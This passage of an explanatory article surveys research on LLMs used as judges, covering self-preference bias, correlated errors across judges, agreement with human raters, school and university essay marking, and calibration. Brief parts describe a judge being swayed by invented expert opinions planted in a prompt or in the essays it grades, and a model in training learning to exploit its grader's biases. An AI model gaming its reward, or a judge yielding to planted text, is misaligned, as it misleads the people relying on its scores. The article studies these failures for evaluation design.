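That share needs a baseline. An unbiased judge whose verdicts never depended on order would choose its own answer both times in half the pairs, while one that always picked the first answer would never do so. The baseline comes from the same judge's verdicts on pairs of rivals:

self-preference = P(own answer wins both times) − P(a given rival's answer wins both times)

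| Judge | Own answer wins both times | Baseline | Self-preference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 (0324) | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Hunyuan A13B | 23.6% | 38.8% | −15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured their rivals', and three showed no clear bias. The quality of a model's answers didn't predict its bias. LongCat, DeepSeek V3 and Claude all wrote good answers, but one strongly favoured itself, one was nearly neutral and one marked itself down.

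In the study, thirteen models could reliably pick the better of two clearly unequal answers. Six of them favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four marked themselves down by more than 8, and three were in between. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reported the study as evidence that smarter models aren't fairer judges and may be more biased, but the results support only the first claim.

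The method has weaknesses. The scores that GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave to the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, over twice the cut-off for calling two answers equal. If these two models overrated Claude's answers, Claude's preference for its rivals' answers would have been correct. Three human experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality, and their groups matched the automatic method's on 79.8 percent of pairs. The researchers had chosen pairs that were difficult to judge.

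The baseline also removes less than Yang and colleagues suggest. They intend it to cancel out general style preferences, but each rival takes a turn as the "given" one, so a preference for bullet points raises the count for one rival and lowers it for another, leaving the average unchanged. If LongCat rates answers with bullet points higher and uses bullet points more than its rivals do, that style bias still counts as self-preference.

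In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions, and each favoured its own. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed it. Quality can't explain this, because even the two Qwen models whose answers came last overall favoured their own. Part of the gap arises because each of the other seven judges pushes an answer down slightly by promoting its own, but this would account for only about 0.15 of a position if all eight were equally biased.

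Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked itself down in the first study, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 5, favoured itself in the second. The model, subject and method all differed between the studies, so any of them could explain the change. A project that uses a judge to compare the judge's own answers with others should measure the bias on its own task.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

When questions have checkable answers, researchers can assess quality without relying on another model's opinion. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. More accurate models chose their own answers more often, and those choices were usually right. When Qwen 2.5 72B chose its own answer on mathematics problems where only one of the two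 answers was correct, its answer was the correct one 96.6 percent of the time.

But when Qwen's answer was wrong and the rival's was right, Qwen still chose its own 86 percent of the time. Both figures can be true because a strong model is seldom the one that is wrong. Suppose that, in 100 problems where only one model is right, Qwen is right on 96 and always chooses its own answer on those. If it also chooses its own answer on three or all four of the others, it is still correct about 97 percent of the time when it chooses itself.

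A judge may prefer its own wrong answer because it repeats a mistake, not because it recognises its own writing. A model that misunderstands a problem when answering it will probably misunderstand it again when judging, and would then prefer any answer containing the same mistake, whoever wrote it. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced these errors.

In the test by Yang and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning sometimes raised self-preference slightly. The difference probably arises because reasoning can uncover a faulty calculation, whereas two equally good answers may contain no fault to find. Making the judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then taking the majority, did reduce self-preference. The reduction averaged 31.5 percent in four strongly biased models, so most of the bias remained.

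### Preference leakage and related models

According to Tech Times, self-preference arises because a model tends to score text higher when it resembles what the model would have written. If so, a judge should also favour text from other models that write like it.

Preference leakage is a judge's bias towards models trained on its own outputs, or on those of a related model. Developers often train a new model on answers written by a stronger one. If the stronger model later judges the new one, it may give higher scores to answers that share its style. Tech Times explains that the same can happen if the judge and the model that wrote the training data belong to the same family, or if one descends from the other. Excluding the judge from the models being ranked doesn't prevent this bias, and outsiders can rarely check for it because most companies don't disclose their training data.

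The evidence that LLM judges favour the output of models from their own family is suggestive but not conclusive. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text, and all of them favoured their own output. Among models based on Qwen, 9 of the 12 pairings of a judge with a related model also showed a positive bias. If coin tosses decided whether each pairing's bias was positive, at least 9 of the 12 would be positive about 7 percent of the time.

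Companies now train their models to have a particular character. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, had models with different trained characters score the same stories. The judge's character shifted the scores, but judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. Judges were also no better at recognising the character of a story's author when that author was from their own model family. The judges therefore seem to have differed mainly in their standards or tastes, and retraining a model's character could change the scores it gives without changing its ability.

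### The same mistakes from different companies

Two judges can be wrong about the same items even if they have never seen each other's writing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and of 349 models to about 12,000 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on the first leaderboard and 42 percent on the second. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33 and 13 percent of the time.

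Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from the questions. Certain wrong answers are tempting to anyone, and a mistake in the answer key would cause all the best models to be marked wrong for the same correct answer.

Shared errors distort rankings when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues graded models using each judge's own answers as the answer key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially related models, and underrated more accurate ones.

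Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 questions. A weaker model is right on 60, including 2 that the judge gets wrong. It loses credit for those 2. Both are wrong on 18 questions, and if they agree on 60 percent of these, the weaker model gains about 11 undeserved marks and scores 69. A stronger model that is right on 90 questions, including 12 that the judge gets wrong, loses 12 marks and gains about 5, for a score of 83. The true gap of 30 points shrinks to 14. (These figures are invented, apart from the 60 percent.)

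Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias when judges assessed free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71 percent of the answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67 percent of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, however, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 41 percent and Llama 3.1 70B scored 51 percent.

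The researchers measured how similar two models were by how much more their answers agreed than their accuracy alone would predict. After they adjusted for the accuracy of the model being judged, all nine judges still gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with correlations between similarity and score from 0.35 to 0.65. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. If that continues, it will get harder to find an independent judge for the best models.

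Shared errors matter outside leaderboards too. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for the same job. Around 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with fewer than 1 percent if the employers had chosen at random. Some of that difference is legitimate, because 20 good judges should all reject an unsuitable applicant.

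### The effective number of judges

If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r, then n judges reduce random error only as much as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges would. This follows from the earlier formula for correlated raters, where the part of the error other than bias equals variance × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. Nine judges count as about 3.5 when r is 0.2 and about 1.6 when r is 0.6. However many judges a project adds, the effective number can't exceed 1/r, which is 5 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

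Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven companies. In the main test, MNLI, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A verdict counted as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. SNLI is a similar test. In AlphaNLI, the models chose the likelier of two explanations, and in RewardBench, the better of two chatbot answers. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

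| Test | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge | Prediction for nine independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

The panel beat the best single judge only on MNLI, by a margin that could easily be chance. But a project needs human labels to find out which judge is best. The nine judges averaged 67.5 percent on MNLI, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random would be on average.

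A unanimous verdict is also weaker evidence when judges share errors. When all nine judges agreed on an MNLI item, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, whereas a unanimous verdict from nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be wrong.

Using models from different companies did little to make the judges' errors independent. The average error correlation was 0.39 between models from different companies and 0.44 between models from the same company. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or by error rates estimated from the votes themselves, closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's performance and that predicted for independent judges.

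### What larger and better-chosen panels gain

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges counted as only 2.0 to 2.2 on the same three language tests. The split of the judges' votes matched the split among 100 people about as closely as the votes of 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would. They projected that 32 more judges would add barely 0.1 to that figure. On online comments rated for toxicity, the figure was 1.5 people.

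Asking one model for a percentage may work better than polling many models. In Amin and colleagues' toxicity study, one such estimate was as useful as ratings from three to five people. The comments and methods differed between the two approaches, so a direct test would be useful.

Choosing judges for their differences makes a panel slightly more accurate. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two of them with judges that ranked 15th or lower. The best swaps raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and made its errors more varied. The researchers compared at least thousands of panels on the same items, so part of this gain may be luck.

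A panel is more useful against plain self-preference. If eight judges each raise only their own answer by about one position, each of their answers gains the same amount in the average ranking, about an eighth of a position. Averaging doesn't protect a contestant that isn't on the panel, or remove a style bias that most of the judges share.

### Errors that people share

People's errors are correlated too. Kohli drew 10 of the 100 human labels for each item at random and found that those 10 counted as 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. At the same correlations, nine people would count as 3.9 to 5.5 independent votes, while the nine LLM judges counted as 2.2 to 2.5 on the three language tests.

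This comparison makes people look better than they are, for two reasons. The correct answer is the majority view of the same crowd, so a mistake that most people make counts as correct. Drawing labels at random also treats the raters as interchangeable, which hides any correlation between people who share a culture or workplace.

Real projects often hire raters from a few countries who follow the same guidelines and work the same hours. Bing's labels fell in many places at once during a religious festival, and the rater-state hypothesis holds that shared strain could shift preferences in the same way. If the correlation between raters' errors were only 0.05, a thousand raters would count as about 20 independent ones. Goel and colleagues also cite research showing that human interviewers favour candidates with knowledge and traits like their own.

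A project can do more to reduce shared errors among human raters than among LLM judges. It can recruit people in several countries, spread the work over different days and keep raters from conferring. It can choose which LLMs to use as judges, but it can't control what they learned in training.

### Judges used as a training reward

A bias shared by all the available judges does more damage when their verdicts serve as a reward in training than when they are used to rank finished models. A later check against reliable human ratings can correct the wrong scores in a ranking. A model in training, however, changes to earn a higher score, so it produces more of whatever the judges overrate, such as a confident tone. Adding judges with the same bias doesn't prevent this, and they would also rate the result highly. A model might even learn to produce whatever its grader favors, and it could then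 follow a judge's bias despite having learned that its users wanted something else.

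## How often LLM judges agree with people

Many projects accept an LLM judge if it agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. GPT-4 met that standard in 2023. The strength of this evidence depends on how the researchers treated ties, which people they asked, and whether they compared the judge with one person or a group.

### GPT-4 and the graduate students

Zheng and colleagues wrote the MT-Bench questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding, and gave each question a follow-up. In one example, the chatbot has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. Six chatbots answered the questions, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained as an assistant.

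The 58 human raters cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of these answers. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie whenever its verdict changed with the order. They calculated how often two randomly chosen raters would give the same verdict on the same pair.

| Votes compared | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question, ties counted | 66% | 63% | 33% |
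| First question, ties dropped | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Follow-up, ties counted | 66% | 67% | 33% |
| Follow-up, ties dropped | 85% | 82% | 50% |

In the best-known comparison, GPT-4 agreed with people 85 percent of the time, and people agreed with each other 81 percent of the time. The 4-point lead could be chance, because the human figure comes from only 479 votes. Both figures also exclude ties, which gave GPT-4 an advantage. Excluding ties removed every pair on which GPT-4 contradicted itself, and those were probably the hardest pairs, while a person's vote was removed only if that person chose a tie. With ties counted, GPT-4 was 3 points ahead on the first question and 1 point behind on the follow-up, so it was about level with people.

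In most disagreements, one vote was for a tie and the other was for one of the answers. Based on the vote counts for the first question, this was true of about two thirds of the disagreements between two people and just over 70 percent of those between GPT-4 and a person.

Dropping ties also makes weak judges look better. On votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-3.5 agreed with users 83 percent of the time when ties were excluded, close to GPT-4's 87 percent. With ties included, agreement fell to 54 percent for GPT-3.5 and 64 percent for GPT-4. GPT-3.5's verdicts changed more often when the answers switched places, so excluding ties removed more of its doubtful verdicts.

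Average agreement also depends on which chatbots wrote the answers. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70 percent of the time when two chatbots had similar win rates, and nearly 100 percent when one was far better. A company choosing between two chatbots of similar quality should therefore expect agreement closer to 70 percent than 85.

When a rater disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's explanation. Raters called the explanation reasonable 75 percent of the time and were willing to change their vote 34 percent of the time. The explanations may have included points the raters had missed. But the raters saw an argument for only one side, and a fluent argument can persuade people even when it is wrong.

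### What 85 percent agreement means

Norman and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with 21 newer models. With ties dropped, these judges agreed with the MT-Bench raters 78.8 to 85.1 percent of the time, so the best did no better than GPT-4 had three years earlier. Their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, ranged from 0.376 to 0.511. They conclude that a judge with "85% agreement" on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48, which is only moderate.

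As with Gemini 3.1 Pro's figures, the correction for chance explains only a small part of that gap. If the three possible verdicts are equally common, 85 percent agreement gives a kappa of 0.78, and a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to 65 percent agreement. That 65 percent is almost the same as the 66 percent GPT-4 reached in 2023 with ties counted, which suggests the researchers dropped ties from the percentage but kept them in the kappa.

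RewardBench's human labels contain no ties, so its kappas can be checked against the agreement rates. With two equally common labels, chance agreement is one half, so kappa should be twice the agreement rate minus 1. The reported kappas are close to that.

| Judge on RewardBench | Agreement | Kappa from the formula | Kappa reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.3% | 0.886 | 0.879 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.0% | 0.880 | 0.879 |
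| GPT-4o | 88.3% | 0.766 | 0.745 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 82.9% | 0.658 | 0.616 |

Human raters on MT-Bench agreed with each other on 63 to 67 percent of pairs with ties counted, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45 to 0.50. A judge's kappa of 0.48 is within that range, so it doesn't mean that the judge does worse than people.

The differences among the 21 judges are barely visible on MT-Bench but much larger on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct.

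| Judge | Kappa on MT-Bench | Kappa on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 |
| GPT-4o | 0.451 | 0.309 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.451 | 0.487 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 |

Llama 3.3 ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. A team that chose its judge by agreement with the MT-Bench raters could easily pick one that often can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one. This is partly because the MT-Bench labels are individual opinions, and people are inconsistent, which limits how often any judge can match the labels.

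### The ceiling that human disagreement sets

A short calculation gives a rough idea of that limit. Suppose that one answer in each pair is better, and that each person picks it with probability a. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.81

which gives a = 0.89. Even a perfect judge would then agree with individual people only 89 percent of the time. If a judge picks the better answer with probability j, its agreement with one person is

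j × a + (1 − j) × (1 − a) = 0.85

which gives j = 0.94. On these assumptions GPT-4 was right 94 percent of the time and the average rater 89 percent, and the person was the one in the wrong in about two thirds of their disagreements.

The calculation assumes that everyone makes errors independently, that all pairs are equally hard, and that both percentages describe the same pairs, but none of these assumptions is quite true.

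If some pairs are harder to judge than others, the highest rate at which a judge could agree with people is lower. In an extreme case, people all agree on 62 percent of the pairs and choose at random on the other 38 percent. Two people would still agree 81 percent of the time, but no judge could agree with them more often than that. GPT-4's 85 percent agreement with people suggests that the real pairs weren't so sharply divided, although the 81 and 85 percent figures also come from partly different sets of pairs.

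Shared errors are a more serious problem. If people and GPT-4 all chose the same confident but wrong answer on 10 percent of pairs, the formula would count those verdicts as correct, and GPT-4's real accuracy would be 84 percent rather than 94. The formula estimates how often a judge picks the answer that people usually favour.

If people's errors were independent, GPT-4 should have agreed more often with a majority than with one person, about 92 percent of the time for majorities of three. In the MT-Bench data, Zheng and colleagues found 85 percent agreement in both cases. This is only weak evidence against independence, because the average pair of answers had about 1.6 votes, so the "majority" was often a single person.

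### A fair human benchmark

Zheng and colleagues also point out that a judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose that three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, or 33 percent. A judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people, or 67 percent, and with the majority. The judge has a higher agreement rate than the human raters even though it gave the same verdict as two of them.

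It is misleading to compare a judge's agreement with a group's verdict to the agreement between two individuals. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) warns against this comparison after finding that LLM judges matched the majority of human raters more often than the raters matched each other. The paper's preferred judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was still biased. It was stricter than the majority in all seven cases where they disagreed on whether an answer was complete.

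He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, gave people the same advantage as the judge. They used three sets of human ratings from software engineering and compared the judge with the median rating for each item. They then took each human rater out in turn and compared that person with the median of the others. The table shows four of their results for the judges that earlier studies had found best, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. (A commit message is a programmer's note about a change to the code.)

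| What raters scored | Two people | Judge and median | One person and median of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a commit message explains the reason for a change | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Whether a commit message describes the change | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| How readable a piece of code is | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Whether a summary of Java code covers its content | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

In the first and third rows, the judge does better than people under the usual comparison but not under the fair one. The difference in the first row is small, and the difference for readability could be due to chance. In the other two rows, the judge does clearly worse than people under both comparisons.

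GPT-4-turbo seemed to do especially well on code summaries that people disagreed about. Where all three raters gave different marks for content, its alpha with their median was 0.41 to 0.45, while agreement among the raters was close to zero. He et al. then put one rater in the judge's place and counted summaries as disputed when the other two disagreed. That rater had an even larger lead than GPT-4-turbo did under the same conditions. Selecting items because certain raters disagreed makes those raters look inconsistent and almost anyone else look good by comparison.

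The researchers also ran Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with the original prompts. These models scored 0.60 to 0.64 on the reason for a change, below the older GPT-4's 0.75. They scored 0.45 to 0.54 on describing the change, above GPT-4's 0.41. None of the three beat the original judge in more than four of nine comparisons.

This is weak evidence that newer models are no better at judging. The original studies each tried several judges on the same ratings and reported the best, which favours the older models. Alpha also falls if a judge marks more harshly than people do, even if it ranks the items in the same order. Still, given this result, a team can't assume a stronger model will agree more closely with its raters.

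### School essays

No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* describes an assessment of about 70,000 pieces of writing by pupils aged 11 to 14 at 177 British secondary schools. Teachers made 133,983 pairwise decisions, and the AI agreed with 83 percent of them.

The company first asked a model to mark each piece, but some marks were baffling, so it switched to comparisons. When schools follow its advice to leave 90 percent of the comparisons to AI, teachers still see each piece twice. In this assessment, teachers saw each piece nearly four times on average, so some schools must have relied much more on teachers.

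No More Marking explained to a reader that the 83 percent agreement figure comes from combining all the comparisons, human and AI, into one scale. A teacher's decision counts as an agreement if the piece the teacher chose ends up with the higher score. The figure therefore doesn't directly compare the teacher's and the AI's verdicts on the same two essays. Most of the verdicts behind the scale come from the AI, but the teacher's own decision is also included, which raises agreement slightly.

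It is therefore hard to say whether 83 percent matches human performance. *The black box of AI assessment*, by the company's director of education, Christodoulou, and its chief executive, Wheadon, puts agreement between two people at about 85 percent and between AI and people at 82 to 83 percent. If 85 percent is how often two individual teachers agree, the ceiling calculation implies that a teacher would agree with an accurate scale about 92 percent of the time, so 83 percent would be well short of human performance. If the company measured human agreement against a scale too, the AI is only a couple of points behind.

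The size of the disagreements is more reassuring. According to No More Marking's *Can you find the AI howler?*, the scale runs from about 300 to 700, with a standard deviation of about 40. Half of the 22,913 disagreements involved pieces no more than 15 points apart, and only 324 involved pieces more than 80 points apart. The table shows estimated rates of disagreement between teachers and the scale for each score gap, assuming that scores follow a bell curve and that the company paired pieces at random.

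| Gap between the two pieces | Estimated decisions | Disagreements | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 points | 28,000 | 11,500 | 41% |
| 15 to 45 points | 49,000 | 9,200 | 19% |
| Over 45 points | 57,000 | 2,300 | 4% |
| Over 80 points (part of the row above) | 21,000 | 324 | 1.5% |

A teacher's choice predicted the higher-scoring piece only slightly better than chance when the two pieces were nearly equal in quality. Disagreement was rare when the gap was large.

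No More Marking attributes all of the very large disagreements to human error. It says teachers clicked the wrong button, or bad handwriting put them off a good piece that the AI had transcribed accurately. This is plausible, since an error rate of 1.5 percent would produce all 324 of these disagreements, and some teachers agreed on a second look that the AI was probably right. But the company sells the service and decided for itself who was wrong. It does accept that the AI erred in a few smaller disagreements.

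The method also makes human slips easier to find than the AI's. A teacher's wrong click stands out because the scale averages many other verdicts on the same pieces. If the AI makes one bad comparison, its other verdicts on those pieces outweigh it, and the slip never appears in the list of disagreements. This is an advantage of averaging, but it means the list can't show how often a single AI verdict is badly wrong. An AI error shows up only if the AI misjudges a piece repeatedly and a teacher disagrees.

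Agreement was slightly lower in an earlier trial with 5,251 pupils at 44 schools. Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could 'revolutionise' assessment* reports that the AI agreed with 81 percent of 3,640 human decisions. In the company's previous assessment of that age group, which used only human judges, the judges agreed with each other 87 percent of the time.

For 2,297 of these pupils, the company also had scores from a similar assessment the previous September. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.65, compared with 0.58 between two earlier rounds that people had judged. A less noisy measure of writing ability should produce a higher correlation, but so could a judge that relied on something simpler and steadier, such as length. Christodoulou and Wheadon use length as an example of a reliable but meaningless measure.

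Agreement on ordinary essays doesn't measure how well a judge copes with pupils who try to fool it. Before it adopted AI judges, No More Marking tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 48 stories by ten-year-olds. When the prompt included two invented experts who preferred the weaker story, the model reversed 75 percent of its decisions, and its agreement with teachers fell to 15 percent. In another test, fake expert comments at the end of two stories changed which one it preferred. Christodoulou has since looked for ways to trick the current judges and found none, but the company still lists protection against gaming as work to be done.

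Its main safeguard is that teachers see every piece twice, but they may look only briefly. In the earlier trial, one head of department did the human judging for 269 pupils in 72 minutes. If each piece came up twice, that is about 16 seconds per comparison, which is enough to notice a planted message but perhaps not to judge two similar essays carefully.

### Specialist fields

Teachers judging children's writing and GPT-4 judging chatbot answers both needed mostly general knowledge. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, each with one answer from GPT-4o and one from GPT-3.5, in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answers in their own fields, and the researchers later asked lay people the same questions.

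| Agreement on the better answer | Diet | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 told to act as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and lay people | 80% | 80% |

GPT-4 often overlooked advice that the experts considered inaccurate or harmful. One psychologist objected strongly to an answer that told someone what condition they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 also tended to judge more detailed answers as clearer, whereas the experts wanted short answers that a worried client could follow.

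A team that compared GPT-4 only with lay people would have seen 80 percent agreement and might have trusted it with medical advice. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 agrees more with lay people because AI companies mostly train models on lay people's preferences.

The study is small, however. All of GPT-4's figures in the table are multiples of 4 percent, as they would be if the researchers compared it with one group verdict on each of 25 questions. In that case, telling GPT-4 to act as an expert improved its result by one question in each field, and the difference between experts and lay people is four or five questions. The comparison with 75 and 72 percent would also unfairly favor GPT-4, because one expert would agree with a group of experts more often than with another individual expert.

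Specialist work doesn't always reduce agreement. In *PRBench* (2025), experts and LLM judges decided whether answers to 101 professional tasks met each criterion on a detailed list. Two experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.589. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts at 0.605, o4-mini at 0.603 and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.535. Deciding whether an answer contains a particular point is a narrower task than deciding which of two answers would serve a patient better, and the expert who wrote the list has already done much of the difficult thinking.

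Models have more trouble matching people's judgments when the task is to interpret messages. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) compared five models with three people who labelled messages by theme, where one message could have several labels. It measured overlap as the number of labels two raters shared divided by the number that either used. Overlap averaged about 0.52 between people but 0.30 between people and models. GPT-5.5 reached 0.33 and GPT-4o 0.23.

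The models overlapped with each other by 0.37 to 0.68, so they seem to share a way of reading the messages that differs from people's. These figures don't show whose reading is better. The human figure comes from only the 284 messages, out of 2,210, that more than one person had labelled, and those may have been easier or harder than the rest.

Agreement varies too much for one figure to describe a judge in general. Norman and colleagues cite JUDGE-BENCH, a 2025 study by Bavaresco and colleagues that tested 11 LLM judges on 20 language tasks. The study recommends checking a judge against human labels for the particular task before using it.

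### When lawyers disagree

On some tasks, agreement is limited even among experienced professionals. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 practising lawyers to assess legal work, such as a summary of a contract or questions for a witness or juror. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the work for 30 tasks, with instructions to make each version excellent, good or intermediate. For some tasks the lawyers picked the better of two versions, and for others they scored each version against a rubric, a list of criteria that legal experts had written for the task.

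The lawyers' preferences matched the majority of other lawyers only 66.2 percent of the time. They disagreed partly because they usually saw different versions at each quality level. Even so, an LLM judge that agreed with individual lawyers on 65 percent of these comparisons might be doing about as well as a lawyer, while the same figure on an easy task would be poor.

Comparisons identified the intended quality level better than rubrics did, and took less than half the time.

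| Lawyers' method | Version with the higher intended quality came out ahead | Median time per assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two versions | 66.9% | 1.9 minutes |
| Scoring with a rubric | 54.2% | 4.7 minutes |

Eight LLM judges also identified the intended level more often by comparing versions than by using rubrics. One reason rubrics did badly is that versions of different quality got the same score on about three quarters of the individual criteria. So a judge could agree with experts on individual criteria as often as experts agree with each other, as two of the three judges in *PRBench* did, and still fail to tell excellent work from mediocre work. GPT-5.4 also gave better versions more points but deducted more from them, and its rubric scores became much more useful once the researchers removed the deductions.

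Yang and colleagues also compared the models' rankings of the three quality levels with the lawyers' rankings. For GPT-5.4, the average correlation was 0.375 with comparisons and 0.200 with rubrics. For the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, the averages were 0.611 and 0.242. Each task has only three levels to rank, so swapping two of them changes its correlation a great deal, and 30 tasks are too few to conclude that the smaller model is the better judge.

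The lawyers may have preferred the better work largely because it was longer. The versions intended to be better were usually longer, so the researchers made new pairs with the length difference reversed and collected 300 more comparisons. They estimate that about 66 percent of the advantage over chance was associated with length. If that held for all the comparisons, the lawyers' 66.9 percent would fall to about 56, close to the result for rubrics. This isn't necessarily a bias, since longer legal work may be better because it covers more exceptions. But an LLM judge could agree with these lawyers fairly often just by choosing the longer document.

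## Calibrating LLM scores and correcting the estimates built on them

A judge can put essays in the right order and still give most of them the wrong mark. This does little harm if a project only needs a ranking, but it matters more when the mark determines who gets a first-class degree, or when a company reports what share of its chatbot's answers were correct. Calibration is how well a judge's scores match true quality, or how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right. LLM judges are often badly calibrated, but a small set of human labels can correct an average calculated from their verdicts.

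### Marks that bunch in the middle

OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment*, a May 2026 report from a research project led at the University of Cambridge, compares AI marks with examiners' marks on 761 psychology essays. The essays were degree work submitted by 125 students at three British universities. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash marked each one out of 100. The researchers tried 27 prompts per model on a fifth of the essays and kept the best. They then combined the three models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models.

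The AI gave the same degree band as the examiners (first, upper second, lower second, third or fail) between 35 and 65 percent of the time. The table shows the results for the combined marks.

| University | Same degree band | Average difference in marks | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.36 |

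Every model gave strong work lower marks than examiners did and weak work higher marks. On average, the AI gave several points less to essays that examiners marked at 75 and several points more to those they marked at 50. The AI and examiners agreed on average for marks in the upper 50s to low 60s.

Some of this drop would happen with any second marker. Suppose that the average mark is 62 and that two examiners' marks for the same essay correlate at 0.6. Essays that the first examiner marks at 75 tend to be good, but their marks also tend to include some luck, so the second examiner would give them about 62 + 0.6 × 13 = 70 on average. A drop of several points for the top essays is therefore weak evidence of a fault in the AI.

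The spread of the marks is better evidence. OPRAISE divided the spread of each model's marks by the spread of the examiners' marks, and the ratio ranged from 0.47 (Gemini at Cambridge) to 0.82 (Claude at Nottingham). A second examiner would have a ratio of about 1. But random error increases the spread of an examiner's marks, so in the example above a marker who made no random errors would have a ratio of √0.6, or 0.77. The highest ratios may therefore only mean that the model makes less random error than an examiner, but a ratio of 0.47 shows that the model bunches its marks together.

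Some of the 27 prompts told the model how marks are usually distributed, and some also told it to correct its own bias, but even the best prompts left the marks bunched. Rerunning the models wouldn't have helped either. When they marked 100 of the essays again over five days, Gemini and Claude gave nearly every essay the same mark each time, and GPT-5.4 did so for 84 percent.

According to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, the researchers suspect that results differed between the three universities because their grade ranges differed. Cambridge had the narrowest range, and a judge that gives every essay a middling mark will match the human grade band more often where most essays are middling. This can't be the whole explanation, because a narrow range also makes essays harder to rank, yet the AI ranked essays most accurately at Cambridge.

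A university could stretch the AI's marks to match the spread of the examiners' marks, but this can make them less accurate. Suppose the examiners' marks have a standard deviation of 10, the AI's have a standard deviation of 5, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The AI's typical error is then 8.7 points. Stretching its marks to a standard deviation of 10 restores the right number of firsts but raises the typical error to 10 points, because it also stretches the AI's mistakes. A team that picks the prompt with the lowest typical error will therefore tend to pick one that bunches the marks.

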